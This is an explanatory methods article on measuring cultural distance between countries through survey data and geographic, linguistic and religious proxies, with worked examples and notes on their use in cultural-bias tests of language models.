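# Geographic, linguistic and religious distance as measures of cultural distance, and their use in testing AI

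## What cultural distance is and why researchers use substitutes for it

Cultural distance is a numerical measure of how much two populations differ in their values, beliefs, norms and practices. Economists and management scholars use it to study trade and foreign investment. Psychologists use it to judge how well a finding from one country might apply in others, and people who evaluate AI systems have begun to use it too. Researchers often calculate it from geographic distance, language families or religious statistics because these are available for almost every country, unlike good surveys of people's values.

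### What goes into the number

To say whether Japan or Norway is culturally further from the United States, a researcher must first choose which populations to compare, which traits to compare them on, and a formula for combining the differences into one number.

Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020) made all of these choices in *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*. They used whole countries as their populations and answers to the World Values Survey (WVS) as their traits. The WVS is a repeated survey of values and beliefs with national samples from many countries. Their formula was the cultural fixation index (CFST), which gives the share of variation in answers that lies between two groups. Japan's distance from the United States is 0.115 (95% confidence interval 0.112 to 0.119), and Norway's is 0.124 (0.118 to 0.131). Norway is only slightly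 further, and the two intervals overlap slightly.

Choosing different populations or traits could also have changed the answer. Countries are convenient populations to compare, but they are not always uniform. The regions of India are 0.11 apart on average by the same measure, almost as far as Japan is from the United States, while American regions differ by only 0.01. Muthukrishna and colleagues kept questions about traits they judged people could pass on culturally and dropped demographic ones. A list of questions about family life alone might put Japan and Norway in a different order.

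If everybody in one country answers 5 to a question on a scale from 1 to 9, while in another country half the people answer 1 and half answer 9, the two averages are identical. A formula that compares averages therefore gives a distance of zero, although no two people from different countries agree. The Kogut–Singh index, long the standard measure in management research, uses national averages, whereas CFST compares the whole spread of answers. In *Ancestry and culture*, the economists Spolaore and Wacziarg regard defining cultural distance as an even bigger obstacle than the lack of data.

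A survey-based distance is computed from how people in two countries answered the same questions. Each country pair counts as one observation. There are n(n−1)/2 pairs among n countries, so the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of countries.

The figures for Japan and Norway come from an anchored scale, a list of distances measured from one reference country. Such a list is easy to misread because two countries at similar distances from the reference country can still differ from each other. Japan and Norway are close together on the American scale, but their distances from China are 0.118 and 0.206. Even two reference countries may not be enough to show how far apart two others are. Sweden and Colombia are about equally far from the United States (0.115 and 0.102) and about equally far from China (0.186 and 0.182), but they are 0.261 from each other. That is farther than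 any country on the American scale is from the United States, the farthest being Egypt at 0.234.

Researchers usually compare two lists of distances by computing a correlation, written r, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the lists rise and fall together. Squaring it gives the shared variance, the proportion of the variation in one list that a straight-line fit to the other accounts for. Muthukrishna and colleagues found that the American scale correlates at .94 with a scale anchored in Canada and at .83 with one anchored in Britain, which gives shared variances of 88% and 69%. The British scale therefore leaves almost a third of the variation in the American scale unaccounted for, even though both countries are rich and English-speaking.

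### Why researchers use proxies

A proxy is an easily measured quantity that a researcher uses in place of the one they want. For example, a researcher who wants to know the cultural distance between Norway and Laos, but has no survey data from Laos, can use the distance in kilometres between Oslo and Vientiane instead.

The surveys have large gaps. Spolaore and Wacziarg (2015), in *Ancestry, Language and Culture*, started from 740 WVS questions about values, but many had been asked in only some of the countries. To avoid losing countries, they dropped questions, which left 98 questions, 74 countries and 2,701 country pairs. Using a classification tree of languages and data on which languages are spoken where, they could compute linguistic distances for 157 countries and 12,246 pairs, more than four times as many. Geographic distance can be computed for every country because all have known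 coordinates. The WVS questionnaires also go back only to 1981, so they don't help researchers studying trade in 1960.

Unlike geographic distances, survey results also depend on how people use rating scales, which differs between societies. Some prefer the extremes and others the middle. Muthukrishna and colleagues merged answers such as "very important" and "rather important" so that this would not be mistaken for a difference in values, but merging also removed real differences of degree.

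Researchers need a reason beyond convenience to expect a proxy to correlate with values. For language and religion, the usual reason is inheritance. Parents pass on language, religion and values together, with changes, so populations that separated recently have had less time to diverge in any of them. Spolaore and Wacziarg use a simple model of this, in which culture is a position on a line and each population takes random steps up or down. Two sibling populations share the first step and take only the second separately. A cousin population, which split off earlier, takes both steps on its own. If every step has size 1, the siblings end up an average of 1 apart, and the cousin ends up an average of 1.5 from each of them.

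That is true only on average. In this version of the model, the cousin is closer to a given sibling than the other sibling is in 3 of 16 cases, further away in 6, and equally close in 7. The model also leaves out real-world contact, conquest and migration.

Hong Kong, for example, is about 40 times as far from Great Britain as from China in genetic distance, another common proxy, which is based on how often gene variants occur in each population. Muthukrishna and colleagues nevertheless describe it as culturally similar to both, after more than a century of British presence. Linguistic distance is too coarse for some comparisons. A language tree barely separates the United States from Canada, Great Britain or Australia, though their survey-based cultural distances from it range from 0.026 to 0.046. Geographic distance can rank countries in the wrong order. Mexico borders the United States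 and Australia lies across the Pacific, but Australia's cultural distance from the United States is less than half of Mexico's.

### Barrier or stand-in

Trade economists have used distance the longest. Their gravity models explain trade between two countries partly by the distance between them. According to *Conceptualizing and measuring distance in international business research* (Beugelsdijk, Ambos and Nell, 2018), Beckerman broadened the idea in 1956 by suggesting that perceived or "psychic" distance explains part of the trade within Europe. Researchers of the Uppsala school used this idea in the 1970s to explain which foreign markets firms enter, and in 1988 Kogut and Singh supplied the formula for measuring distance that most management scholars have used since. Economists still apply the concept to new questions, such as how firms source goods around the world (Gorodnichenko, Kukharskyy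 and Roland, 2023, *Cultural Distance, Firm Boundaries, and Global Sourcing*).

Psychologists want a measure of cultural distance to help them choose samples. Muthukrishna and colleagues point out that a test of whether an American finding generalises has more power in Yemen than in Australia, and that the reverse is true for a finding from Turkey. AI evaluators ask whether a model's output, such as a set of recipes, differs more between countries that are culturally further apart.

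These researchers need different things from a proxy. Some treat distance as a barrier in its own right, or as a control variable, meaning a factor whose influence they want to remove before studying another. Longer distances raise the cost of freight, and firms that use different languages need a translator for their contracts, whatever the two populations believe about religion or family. For this use, researchers only need to show that the outcome changes with distance when other factors are held constant.

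Other researchers use distance as a stand-in for differences in values. For them, distance matters only to the extent that it tracks how people would answer a survey, and showing that it does requires comparing it with survey-based distances for the relevant country pairs. A successful trade model cannot show this, because linguistic distance could reduce trade through translation costs alone.

The two uses overlap in practice. Beugelsdijk and colleagues suggest that a researcher who distrusts cultural indices could control for economic distance instead, since economic development affects values. That may work well as a control, but the researcher then can't separate the effect of culture from that of economic differences.

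Tests of AI use geographic distance as a stand-in for cultural distance. Freight costs don't affect what a language model writes, so a link between distance in kilometres and the model's output is interesting because that distance might correlate with cultural differences. But it also correlates with differences in climate and crops, which matter a good deal for recipes.

### Shenkar's criticism and the replies

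Geographic distance is convenient to work with because, as Beugelsdijk and colleagues set out, it is the same in both directions, changes continuously and stays constant over time. Differences between societies, by contrast, may look larger from one side than from the other, change abruptly at a border, and shift as countries change.

This was the core of the management scholar Oded Shenkar's criticism. In *Cultural Distance Revisited*, Shenkar (2001) argued that the concept rests on hidden assumptions, including that cultural distance is symmetric, that it is stable, and that one dimension can capture it. Looking back in *Beyond cultural distance*, Shenkar (2012) called these assumptions illusions and questioned whether researchers should keep using the measure at all.

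*Cultural distance asymmetry in expatriate adjustment* (Selmer, Chiu and Shenkar, 2007) provides some direct evidence on symmetry. It compared German executives posted to the United States with American executives posted to Germany. Any symmetric measure gives both groups the same distance, but the Germans had adjusted better, socially and psychologically, after the researchers allowed for the length of the posting. This is a problem for anyone who uses cultural distance to predict how hard a move will be. It is less clear that it is a problem for the distance itself, since the United States may just be an easier place for foreigners to settle. The difference between two sets of survey answers, or two sets of recipes, is the same in both directions, so the objection matters more when distance is used to measure a barrier than when it is used as a stand-in for differences like these.

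Beugelsdijk and colleagues concede that cultures change, but reply that many countries have moved in the same direction, for example towards more individualism. If countries move together, the gaps between them stay roughly the same. Scores from the 1970s could then be out of date as descriptions of a country but still usable for measuring distances. How far this holds for a particular pair of countries has to be checked with data.

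They advise researchers to use a composite number for a claim about cultural difference in general, and the distance on a single dimension, such as individualism, for a claim about that dimension. Swapping one for the other as a "robustness check" tests a different claim.

Other defenders accepted most of the criticism but kept the concept. Zaheer, Schomaker and Nachum (2012), in *Distance without direction*, thought most distance measures, not only cultural ones, share these flaws. They proposed recording direction, allowing for asymmetry and explaining how distance produces its effects. Kogut himself joined Cuypers, Ertug and colleagues (2018) in a reply, *The making of a construct*, which sorts the objections by whether they concern the concept, the algorithm or the data. This distinction is useful because flaws in Hofstede's old survey data (the usual input to the Kogut–Singh index) don't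 invalidate the idea of distance.

Shenkar and his co-authors moved away from distance altogether. Shenkar, Luo and Yeheskel (2008), in *From "distance" to "friction"*, offered friction as the better metaphor, and Shenkar, Tallman and colleagues (2020), in *National Culture and International Business*, proposed studying the contact between firms as it unfolds. That approach makes sense for a merger, but it offers little to someone comparing texts about two countries, because no two parties meet.

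A separate objection to anchored scales applies almost unchanged to AI tests. Harzing (2016), in *Should we distance ourselves from the cultural distance concept?*, reports a review, with Markus Pudelko, of over 90 publications on how firms enter foreign markets. Most included only one home country or one host country, and in all of those, that country's characteristics explained the results at least as plausibly as distance did. In their own data on more than 800 subsidiaries, covering fifteen home and nine host countries, distance explained little once they accounted for the countries themselves.

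Beugelsdijk and colleagues measured the distance in institutional quality between the United States and 196 other countries. It correlates at −.97 with the quality of institutions in those countries, so in this sample being far from the United States is practically the same variable as being badly governed. With Zimbabwe as the base country, the correlation is +.98. *Is Distance the Same Across Cultures?* (2014) proposes that cultural distance measures something different for each base country. An AI test that measures every distance from the United States is open to the same doubt, which using all country pairs reduces.

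### Reliability and validity

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what its user intends it to measure. The distance from Tokyo to Washington can be measured very reliably, but that does not make it a valid measure of how differently Japanese and Americans think.

Survey-based distances need the same scrutiny. The narrow interval around Japan's 0.115 comes from recomputing the distance on 1,000 random resamples of the data, so it is evidence that the measure is reliable, but not that the WVS questions are the right ones. One check on validity is whether different attempts to measure the same thing agree. Beugelsdijk and colleagues computed cultural distances from several rival sets of national scores, including Hofstede's. The resulting lists correlate with each other at only .01 to .32, so even the two that match best share about 10% of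 their variance. Changing the formula while keeping the data matters far less. The Kogut–Singh index and ordinary straight-line distance correlate at .89 to .97. Beugelsdijk and colleagues leave open whether the rival surveys capture different parts of culture or some of them are poor instruments. In either case, a proxy that disagrees with one survey-based distance may still be a valid measure of cultural distance.

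For an AI benchmark built on these distances, reliability depends on whether the same model gets the same result with fresh output or a different selection of countries. Validity depends on whether larger differences in output between distant countries reflect their cultures or something more superficial, such as a habit of attaching different place names and ingredients to each country.

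## Measuring geographic distance between countries

Geographic distance is measured between points, but a country is an area, so the distance between two countries depends on which points a researcher chooses to represent them.

### Choosing the points

The simplest method is to measure between one city in each country, usually the capital. *Shared cultural ancestry predicts the global diffusion of democracy* uses capitals on the grounds that most of a nation's people typically live in and around them. This assumption is reasonable for Denmark but not for the United States. Head and Mayer (2002), in *Illusory Border Effects*, point out that one could defend Washington, New York or St. Louis as the American centre, and that most trade studies used Chicago.

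Many researchers use CEPII's *GeoDist*, a free dataset from a French institute for international economics that covers 225 countries. It contains distances between capitals (distcap) and between the most populous cities (dist). Mayer and Zignago (2011), in *Notes on CEPII's distances measures*, list 13 countries whose capital they considered too small to be the economic centre. These include the United States, Canada, Australia, Brazil, Turkey, Nigeria and Germany, so the choice between the two measures will affect almost any international test of AI. Germany's main city in GeoDist is Essen, because Mayer and Zignago count a whole built-up area as one city.

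Capitals can also move. In 1997, Kazakhstan moved its capital from Almaty to Astana, almost 1,000 km away. This changed its capital-to-capital distances to other countries, even though most of its people did not move.

The alternative is to use many cities and weight them by population. Mayer and Zignago use the 25 largest cities in each country, with populations from 2004. *The CEPII Gravity Database* (Conte, Cotterlaz and Mayer, 2023) describes the successor dataset, which uses United Nations figures for 1,860 cities with more than 300,000 people and updates the weights every five years. About 82 small territories have no city that large, so the dataset uses their capital to represent the whole country. The dataset also includes a version that weights places by their brightness at night in satellite images, as a sign of economic activity, but this version covers only 1992 to 2012.

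### The formulas, and one pair worked through

The great-circle distance is the shortest path between two points along the surface of a sphere. If the points have latitudes φ₁ and φ₂ and longitudes λ₁ and λ₂, it is

d = 2R · arcsin √[ sin²((φ₂ − φ₁)/2) + cos φ₁ · cos φ₂ · sin²((λ₂ − λ₁)/2) ]

where R is the Earth's radius, about 6,371 km. The Earth is slightly flattened, so newer work, including that of Conte and colleagues, uses an ellipsoid instead. The two results differ by less than 1%, which is far less than the difference that the choice of cities can make.

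With several cities per country, there is a distance for every combination of a city in one country and a city in the other. Head and Mayer combine them with a general formula:

D = ( Σₖ Σₗ wₖ · vₗ · dₖₗ^θ )^(1/θ)

Here dₖₗ is the distance from city k in one country to city l in the other, and wₖ and vₗ are those cities' shares of their countries' populations. The shares must add up to 1 within each country for D to be an average. Setting θ to 1 gives the arithmetic mean (distw in GeoDist). Setting it to −1 gives the harmonic mean (distwces), which is 1 divided by the average of 1/d.

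Canada and the United States show how much this matters. To keep the calculation short, we can represent the United States by New York and Los Angeles, with shares of 0.6 and 0.4, and Canada by Toronto and Vancouver, with shares of 0.7 and 0.3. These shares roughly match the sizes of the four urban areas.

| City pair | Distance (km) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| New York–Toronto | 550 | 0.42 |
| Los Angeles–Toronto | 3,490 | 0.28 |
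| New York–Vancouver | 3,900 | 0.18 |
| Los Angeles–Vancouver | 1,740 | 0.12 |

The arithmetic mean is 0.42 × 550 + 0.28 × 3,490 + 0.18 × 3,900 + 0.12 × 1,740, or about 2,120 km. The harmonic mean is 1 / (0.42/550 + 0.28/3,490 + 0.18/3,900 + 0.12/1,740), or about 1,040 km. The largest cities are 550 km apart and the capitals are 734 km apart, according to *The Influence of Culture on Migration Patterns* (Evan, Fišerová and Elgnerová, 2025). The longest of these four distances is almost four times the shortest. Using the full lists of cities would change the two weighted means somewhat.

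For Australia and the United States, the choice makes little difference. If Sydney stands for Australia and the two American cities stay the same, the arithmetic mean is about 14,420 km and the harmonic mean about 14,150 km, a gap of 2%. Head and Mayer found the same pattern in an idealised case. They placed two equal regions side by side on a line and calculated that the distance between their centres overstates the harmonic distance by 39%. The overstatement falls below 5% once the centres are more than two region-widths apart. The choice of points therefore matters most for neighbours, which are also the pairs where one would most expect geography to be informative.

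Head and Mayer preferred the harmonic mean because trade between two places is roughly inversely proportional to the distance between them. Nearby cities therefore account for most of the trade between two countries, and the harmonic mean is the single distance that would predict the same total trade. The harmonic mean uses an exponent of −1, which may not be right for culture. The arithmetic mean is simpler to interpret, as the expected distance between two people drawn at random, one from each country's listed cities. It seems the better default unless the researcher believes that culture spreads mainly through contact across short distances.

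The harmonic mean is also very sensitive to cities that face each other across a border, such as Detroit and Windsor. If a pair of cities 3 km apart had one thousandth of the total weight in the example above, the harmonic mean would fall from 1,040 km to about 770 km, while the arithmetic mean would fall by about 2 km.

A test that also compares regions or people within one country needs an internal distance. GeoDist uses 0.67 × √(area/π), which approximates the average distance from the centre of a circular country to its inhabitants. This gives nearly 1,200 km for the United States. Using it alongside capital-to-capital distances would place Americans further from each other than from Canadians. Weighted distances avoid this mismatch because they use the same formula within and between countries.

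### Borders, seas and coordinates

Researchers often use other geographic variables alongside distance in kilometres. Spolaore and Wacziarg use the differences in latitude and longitude, and indicators (variables equal to 1 or 0) for whether two countries share a border, whether they share a sea or ocean, and whether either is landlocked or an island.

Measures based on shared borders or oceans need rules for awkward cases. A border indicator gives the short, mountainous border between China and Afghanistan the same value as the one between Canada and the United States. France borders Brazil if French Guiana counts as part of France. A shared ocean is an even looser link, since it connects countries as far apart as Portugal and Angola, which both have Atlantic coasts.

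Subtracting longitudes gives the wrong difference for places on opposite sides of the 180° line. Auckland and Apia, the capital of Samoa, are 13° apart, but subtraction gives 347°. Differences in latitude are useful mainly as a rough guide to climate, and for that purpose it is better to compare distances from the equator. Santiago in Chile and Rabat in Morocco are 67° of latitude apart, but they are almost equally far from the equator and both have a Mediterranean climate. A test that uses recipes should therefore count the two cities as close in latitude.

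Individual coefficients are hard to interpret when all the geographic measures are in one regression. Spolaore and Wacziarg ran such a regression for linguistic distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, and also controlled for genetic distance. Linguistic distance was 0.087 lower for countries that shared a border and 0.059 lower for those that shared a sea. It was also 0.001 lower for each extra 1,000 km between countries, which taken alone would suggest that countries farther apart have slightly more similar languages. This is probably because distance in kilometres overlaps with the differences in longitude and latitude, so its coefficient describes only the association that remains when those differences are held fixed. The full set of measures works well as a control, but a researcher who wants one number for geographic distance should choose a single measure.

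The border indicator can also pick up errors in measured distance, because capital-to-capital distances often overstate how far apart large neighbours are. Head and Mayer argue that part of the apparent effect of adjacency on trade arises this way. If the border effect shrinks when weighted distances replace capital distances, some of it was probably due to mismeasurement.

### Why kilometres might track culture

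One reason geographic distance can serve as a proxy for cultural distance is common descent, which is also the usual argument for using language and religion. For most of history, people who moved did not go far, so closely related populations tended to live near each other. Later migration between neighbours mixed populations that had already separated.

Contact also links geographic distance to cultural distance. Neighbouring countries trade more with each other, and merchants carry recipes, religions and words along with their goods. If trade is inversely proportional to distance, doubling the distance between two countries halves their trade, other things being equal.

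Nearby countries also face similar conditions. *Partner choice does not predict prosociality across countries* lists similar ecologies, climates, institutions and norms among the reasons to expect neighbours to resemble each other. A similar climate can make two countries' recipes alike even if their people's values differ.

Because these influences overlap, researchers cannot tell from a correlation with kilometres which of them is responsible. The overlap also means that neighbouring countries are not independent data points. *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations* (Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson, 2023) reviewed the 100 most-cited cross-national studies of economic development and values and found that few controlled for this non-independence. Without such controls, false positives are more likely.

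### Where the link breaks

Overseas settlement is the clearest exception to the link between geographic and cultural distance. Evan and colleagues computed cultural distances from Hofstede's six national scores and compared them with the distances between capitals. For 25 of 36 rich countries, culturally distant countries also tended to be further away. The pattern was reversed for Australia and New Zealand, which Evan and colleagues attribute to British colonisation. Australia and the United States have a cultural distance of 8, the smallest in the data, compared with a median of 78, but their capitals are 15,945 km apart. The capitals of Denmark and Ukraine are only 1,331 km apart, but their cultural distance of 138 is the second largest.

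Settlement weakens other proxies too. Across all of Spolaore and Wacziarg's country pairs, genetic distance correlates with linguistic distance at 0.22. When they left out every pair with a country in the Americas or Oceania, the correlation rose to 0.41. Running a geographic test with and without those countries is an easy way to see how much settlement affects the result.

Empires can link distant places even where few settlers stayed. Singapore, a former British colony, is more than 15,000 km from Washington, yet Muthukrishna and colleagues put its cultural distance from the United States at 0.038, slightly less than Great Britain's 0.046. Wealth, trade and the use of English may also contribute to this similarity.

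Indicators for colonial history can help, but which countries they link depends on how they are defined. GeoDist's variable for a common coloniser covers only the period after 1945, so it does not link Australia and the United States. The newer Gravity database has a common-coloniser variable that includes earlier empires. GeoDist also has an indicator for pairs that once belonged to the same state or administrative area. It equals 1 for Mexico and the Philippines, some 14,000 km apart, because Spain governed the Philippines as part of New Spain.

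Barriers produce the opposite error, making places less connected than expected from the distance in kilometres. Seoul and Pyongyang are less than 200 km apart, but hardly anyone can travel between them. A straight line from Delhi to Lhasa crosses the Himalayas. Water is harder to classify because it isolates islands, but for much of history ships carried goods more cheaply than carts did, so a sea could also connect two coasts. Travel times would capture some of this, though a researcher would have to decide which century's to use.

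### Kilometres, logarithms, ranks or a border

Even good distance data can give a poor result if the researcher assumes the wrong relation between distance and cultural difference. Using raw kilometres assumes that the step from 8,000 to 9,000 km matters as much as the step from 100 to 1,100 km. This is hard to believe for culture, because the first step might take a traveller from one remote country to another, while the second might take them out of a region where people have intermarried and traded for centuries.

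Logarithms treat equal ratios as equal steps. In base 10, going from 8,000 to 9,000 km adds 0.05, while going from 500 to 1,000 km adds 0.30. Ranks keep only the order. Five pairs from Evan and colleagues, with their capital-to-capital distances, show what each version does:

| Country pair | Kilometres | Log (base 10) | Rank | Shared border |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia–Lithuania | 530 | 2.72 | 1 | 0 |
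| Canada–United States | 734 | 2.87 | 2 | 1 |
| Denmark–Ukraine | 1,331 | 3.12 | 3 | 0 |
| Brazil–Turkey | 10,360 | 4.02 | 4 | 0 |
| Australia–United States | 15,945 | 4.20 | 5 | 0 |

The gap between the last two pairs is 27 times the gap between the first two when measured in kilometres. The two gaps are nearly the same size in logarithms (0.19 and 0.14) and identical in ranks.

A rank correlation is the same for kilometres and for their logarithms, so researchers don't have to choose between them. However, ranks depend on which countries are in the sample. Adding ten European countries creates many new short distances, which widens the gaps in rank between existing pairs even though the distances for those pairs are unchanged.

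The border indicator assumes that only direct neighbours matter, which is the strongest assumption of any of these measures. It may capture something real, since people in countries that share a border tend to give more similar survey answers. But in a test with 15 countries spread across the world, perhaps two or three of the 105 pairs will share a border, and the result will depend heavily on those few.

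Some evidence suggests that distance matters less once it is large. In Evan and colleagues' data, the median distance is 3,227 km for culturally close pairs, 6,710 km for the middle group and 7,733 km for culturally distant pairs. Distance in kilometres separates the close pairs from the rest much better than it separates the middle group from the distant one. A sensible default is therefore the logarithm of distance, with a border indicator added if the sample contains enough neighbours, and a rank correlation as a check. Researchers should choose the measure and the points before they look at the model's output, because anyone who tries all four versions of distance with several ways to choose the points has a good chance of finding a combination that appears to work.

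### What to report

A usable description of a distance measure gives the dataset and its version, the exact variable, the year of the city populations and the list of countries. The variable's name alone is not enough, because GeoDist and the Gravity database both have a variable called dist but take their city populations from different sources, so they can use different cities for the same country. Anyone who calculates the distances themselves should publish the coordinates, the city weights, the exponent θ and whether the formula assumes a sphere or an ellipsoid.

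Researchers should also specify exactly how they transform distances. *Partner choice does not predict prosociality across countries* defines proximity as the inverse of the logged distance, which could mean either 1 divided by the logarithm or the logarithm with its sign reversed. The two are not interchangeable. With 1 divided by the logarithm, even the choice between metres and kilometres changes the relative spacing of the pairs. Writing out the formula with its units removes the ambiguity. For border and sea indicators, researchers should state how they treat overseas territories, which date the boundaries come from and which bodies of water they count as one sea. It is safest to publish the finished table, with one row per country pair, alongside the code that produced it.

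## Measuring linguistic distance between countries

To measure the linguistic distance between two countries, a researcher first needs a number for how different two languages are. Because most countries have speakers of several languages, the researcher also needs a rule for turning distances between languages into a distance between countries.

### Common-language indicators

The simplest measure is an indicator for whether two countries share a language, and its value depends on how sharing is defined. GeoDist has one indicator for a common official language and another for a language that at least 9% of people in each country speak. About 13% of people in the United States speak Spanish at home, so the United States and Mexico share a language under the 9% rule. They would not share one under a 20% rule, and they have no common official language.

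An indicator also hides how many people share the language. *Web use remains highly regional*, a study of similarities in web use between countries, uses speaker shares instead. It covers 460 languages in 174 countries and counts both first and second languages. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the shares of two populations that speak language i, the cosine similarity of the two countries is

similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ / ( √Σaᵢ² · √Σbᵢ² )

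Suppose, for simplicity, that 60% of Belgians speak only Dutch and 40% only French, and that everyone in the Netherlands speaks Dutch and everyone in France speaks French. Belgium's similarity is then 0.83 with the Netherlands and 0.55 with France, whereas a shared-language indicator would be 1 for both pairs. Only identical languages add to this similarity, so Dutch counts as no closer to German than to Chinese.

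The *Domestic and International Common Language (DICL) Database*, by Gurevich, Herman and colleagues, provides 11 ready-made indices for 242 countries, based on 6,674 languages. The indices cover common official languages, common spoken languages (native and acquired) and the similarity between different languages.

### Dow and Karunaratna's five-point scale

Tests of AI have used a slightly finer scale. *Crossing Boundaries* (Carichon, Rampa and Farnadi, 2025) compared recipes for the same dishes from different countries, and *Can LLMs Cook Jamaican Couscous?* (Carichon, Rampa and Farnadi, 2026) extended the comparison to recipes written by language models. Both took their linguistic distances from dow.net.au, the website of the management scholar Douglas Dow.

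Dow and Karunaratna published the original instrument in *Developing a multidimensional instrument to measure psychic distance stimuli* (2006). They first listed each country's major languages, meaning those that more than 20% of the population can speak, even as a second language, or that have special official status. No language reached 20% in Nigeria or Zambia, so they lowered the threshold to 10% there. They then sorted the resulting 34 languages from 38 countries into families, branches and two levels of sub-branches.

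They then scored each country pair on three items:

| Score | L1: closest major languages of the two countries | L2 and L3: people in one country who can speak the other's major language |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Same language | 90% or more |
| 2 | Same first-level sub-branch, different second level | 50% to under 90% |
| 3 | Same branch, different first-level sub-branch | 5% to under 50% |
| 4 | Same family, different branches | 1% to under 5% |
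| 5 | Different families | Under 1% |

L2 measures how common country i's major language is in country j, and L3 measures the reverse. If a country has several major languages, the score is a weighted average. For L2 and L3, close varieties such as High German and Swiss German count as one language. Dow and Karunaratna combined the three items into a single score by principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that keeps as much of the items' variation as possible. They built a religion scale in the same way.

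A later version of the dataset covers 120 countries and 113 major languages. It lists every pair in both directions, so its 14,280 rows represent 7,140 country pairs. Treating the rows as separate observations doubles the apparent sample size.

In *Crossing Boundaries*, Carichon and colleagues describe their measure as the distance between the two closest major languages of each pair of countries. This matches L1 alone, not the combined score, which matters for former colonies. English has special official status in India, so India and Great Britain get an L1 score of 1, the closest possible. The other items in the combined score, which a study using only L1 leaves out, partly correct this. For example, the incidence of English in India scores 3 because roughly one Indian in ten can speak it.

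Dow and Karunaratna designed the scale to explain trade. Most of the indicators they tested, which also covered religion, education and political systems, predicted trade among the 38 countries. Comparing the closest languages makes sense for explaining trade, because an Indian and a British firm can write their contract in English whatever their employees speak at home, but it makes much less sense when the scale is used as a stand-in for differences in values.

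### Language trees

A language tree groups languages by descent. Spolaore and Wacziarg count the groups, or nodes, that two languages share in the tree from Ethnologue, a catalogue of the world's languages. French belongs to Indo-European, then Italic, Romance and Italo-Western, and then to six narrower groups. Italian belongs to the same first four groups and then to Italo-Dalmatian, so the two languages share 4 nodes.

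The tree-based distance is

distance = √( (15 − shared nodes) / 15 )

where 15 is the largest possible number of shared nodes. For French and Italian this is √(11/15), or 0.86. Languages from different families share no nodes and have a distance of 1. Speakers of the same language need a distance of 0, so they must count as sharing all 15 nodes, even though the French branch is only ten levels deep.

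French and Italian resemble each other closely but are 0.86 apart on a scale that ends at 1, partly because the square root makes the first shared nodes count for little. Sharing one node instead of none lowers the distance from 1 to 0.97, while sharing 15 instead of 14 lowers it from 0.26 to 0. English and Hindi share only the Indo-European node, so they are 0.97 apart, almost as far as English and Japanese. A tree-based measure that compares only the largest language in each country therefore puts India and Great Britain near the maximum distance, while L1 puts them at the minimum.

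Dividing by 15 for every pair also affects the distance. *DistaLs*, a toolkit of language distances (van der Goot, Ploeger and colleagues, 2025), bases its tree distance on the shared part of the path as a proportion of the depth of the deeper language. With the classification above and the same number of shared nodes, this would put French and Italian at 1 − 4/10, or 0.6.

### Weighting by speakers

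The simplest way to get from languages to countries is to compare the largest language in each. Spolaore and Wacziarg also compute a weighted version, based on the expected number of shared nodes between two people drawn at random, one from each country:

expected shared nodes = Σᵢ Σⱼ sᵢ · tⱼ · cᵢⱼ

Here sᵢ is the share of the first country's people who speak language i, tⱼ is the share of the second country's people who speak language j, and cᵢⱼ is the number of nodes that languages i and j share. The result replaces the simple count in the distance formula.

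In the simplified Belgium, a Belgian and a French person share 15 nodes with probability 0.4. With probability 0.6 they speak Dutch and French, which share only the Indo-European node. The expected number is 0.4 × 15 + 0.6 × 1 = 6.6, which gives a distance of √(8.4/15), or 0.75. The same calculation for other pairs gives:

| Pair | Largest languages only | Weighted by speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium–Netherlands | 0 | 0.61 |
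| Belgium–France | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Belgium–Belgium | 0 | 0.67 |

Comparing only each country's largest language makes Belgium look identical to the Netherlands and almost unrelated to France. Weighting languages by their share of speakers gives more believable distances for both pairs, but it also puts two random Belgians further apart, on average, than a Belgian and a Dutch person. This is because the weighted distance includes the diversity inside each country as well as the difference between them, so a multilingual country can look far from its neighbours mostly because its own people speak different languages.

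The order of the steps also affects the result. Spolaore and Wacziarg average the nodes and then take the square root. Averaging the distances would give 0.6 × 0.97, or 0.58, for Belgium and France instead of 0.75. Researchers should state whether they averaged nodes or distances, the smallest language they counted, and whether they included second languages. *Shared cultural ancestry predicts the global diffusion of democracy*, for example, includes every language that at least one person in a thousand speaks.

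### Why most country pairs are near the maximum

Across all 12,246 country pairs, Spolaore and Wacziarg's weighted tree distance has a mean of 0.970 and a standard deviation of 0.100, on a scale with a maximum of 1. These figures imply that pairs share, on average, only about 0.7 of a node, out of a possible 15. At most 6% of pairs can have a distance of 0.5 or less, because a larger share would bring the mean below 0.970.

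Most pairs of countries score at or near the maximum linguistic distance, mainly because the world has many language families and two countries picked at random usually have main languages from different ones. The language tree cannot rank these pairs, because it has no distance beyond "unrelated". Taking the square root also moves distantly related languages, such as English and Hindi, close to the maximum.

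A pair with a distance of 0 is almost ten standard deviations below the mean, so a few pairs that share a language can determine a correlation. Suppose a test has 15 countries, three of them English-speaking. The main languages of the other 12 all come from different families, none related to English. Of the 105 pairs, three have a distance of 0 and 102 have a distance of 1. The correlation then only compares three pairs with all the rest, so describing it as a gradual increase with linguistic distance would be misleading.

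Using ranks helps with geographic distance but doesn't solve this problem. Distances based on the largest languages produce a huge number of ties. Weighted distances break many of those ties, but often because of tiny minorities. If 1% of one country's people speak the only language of another, and everyone else in the first country speaks an unrelated language, the distance is 0.995 instead of 1. That trivial difference can make the pair rank as closer than hundreds of others.

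It is better to report how many country pairs share a language, how many have related languages and how many have a distance at or near 1. Researchers can then repeat the test without the pairs that share a language. If the correlation disappears, the original result was an effect of sharing a language, which may still be interesting but is narrower.

### Comparing words

Measures based on words can separate languages more finely than a language family tree. The oldest counts cognates, which are words descended from the same ancestor word. Italian "tavola" and French "table", for example, both come from Latin "tabula". As *Simulating language knowledge across the EU* explains, linguists start with a list of basic meanings that exist in every language being compared. They then collect each language's word for each meaning, judge which words are cognates and calculate the percentage that are.

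Spolaore and Wacziarg use data from Dyen and colleagues (1992), who compared words for 200 meanings across languages. The distance between two languages is the share of meanings for which they have no cognates, so languages with cognates for 150 of the 200 meanings are 0.25 apart. As with distances based on language trees, researchers can calculate the distance between countries from each country's largest language or from all its languages, weighted by number of speakers.

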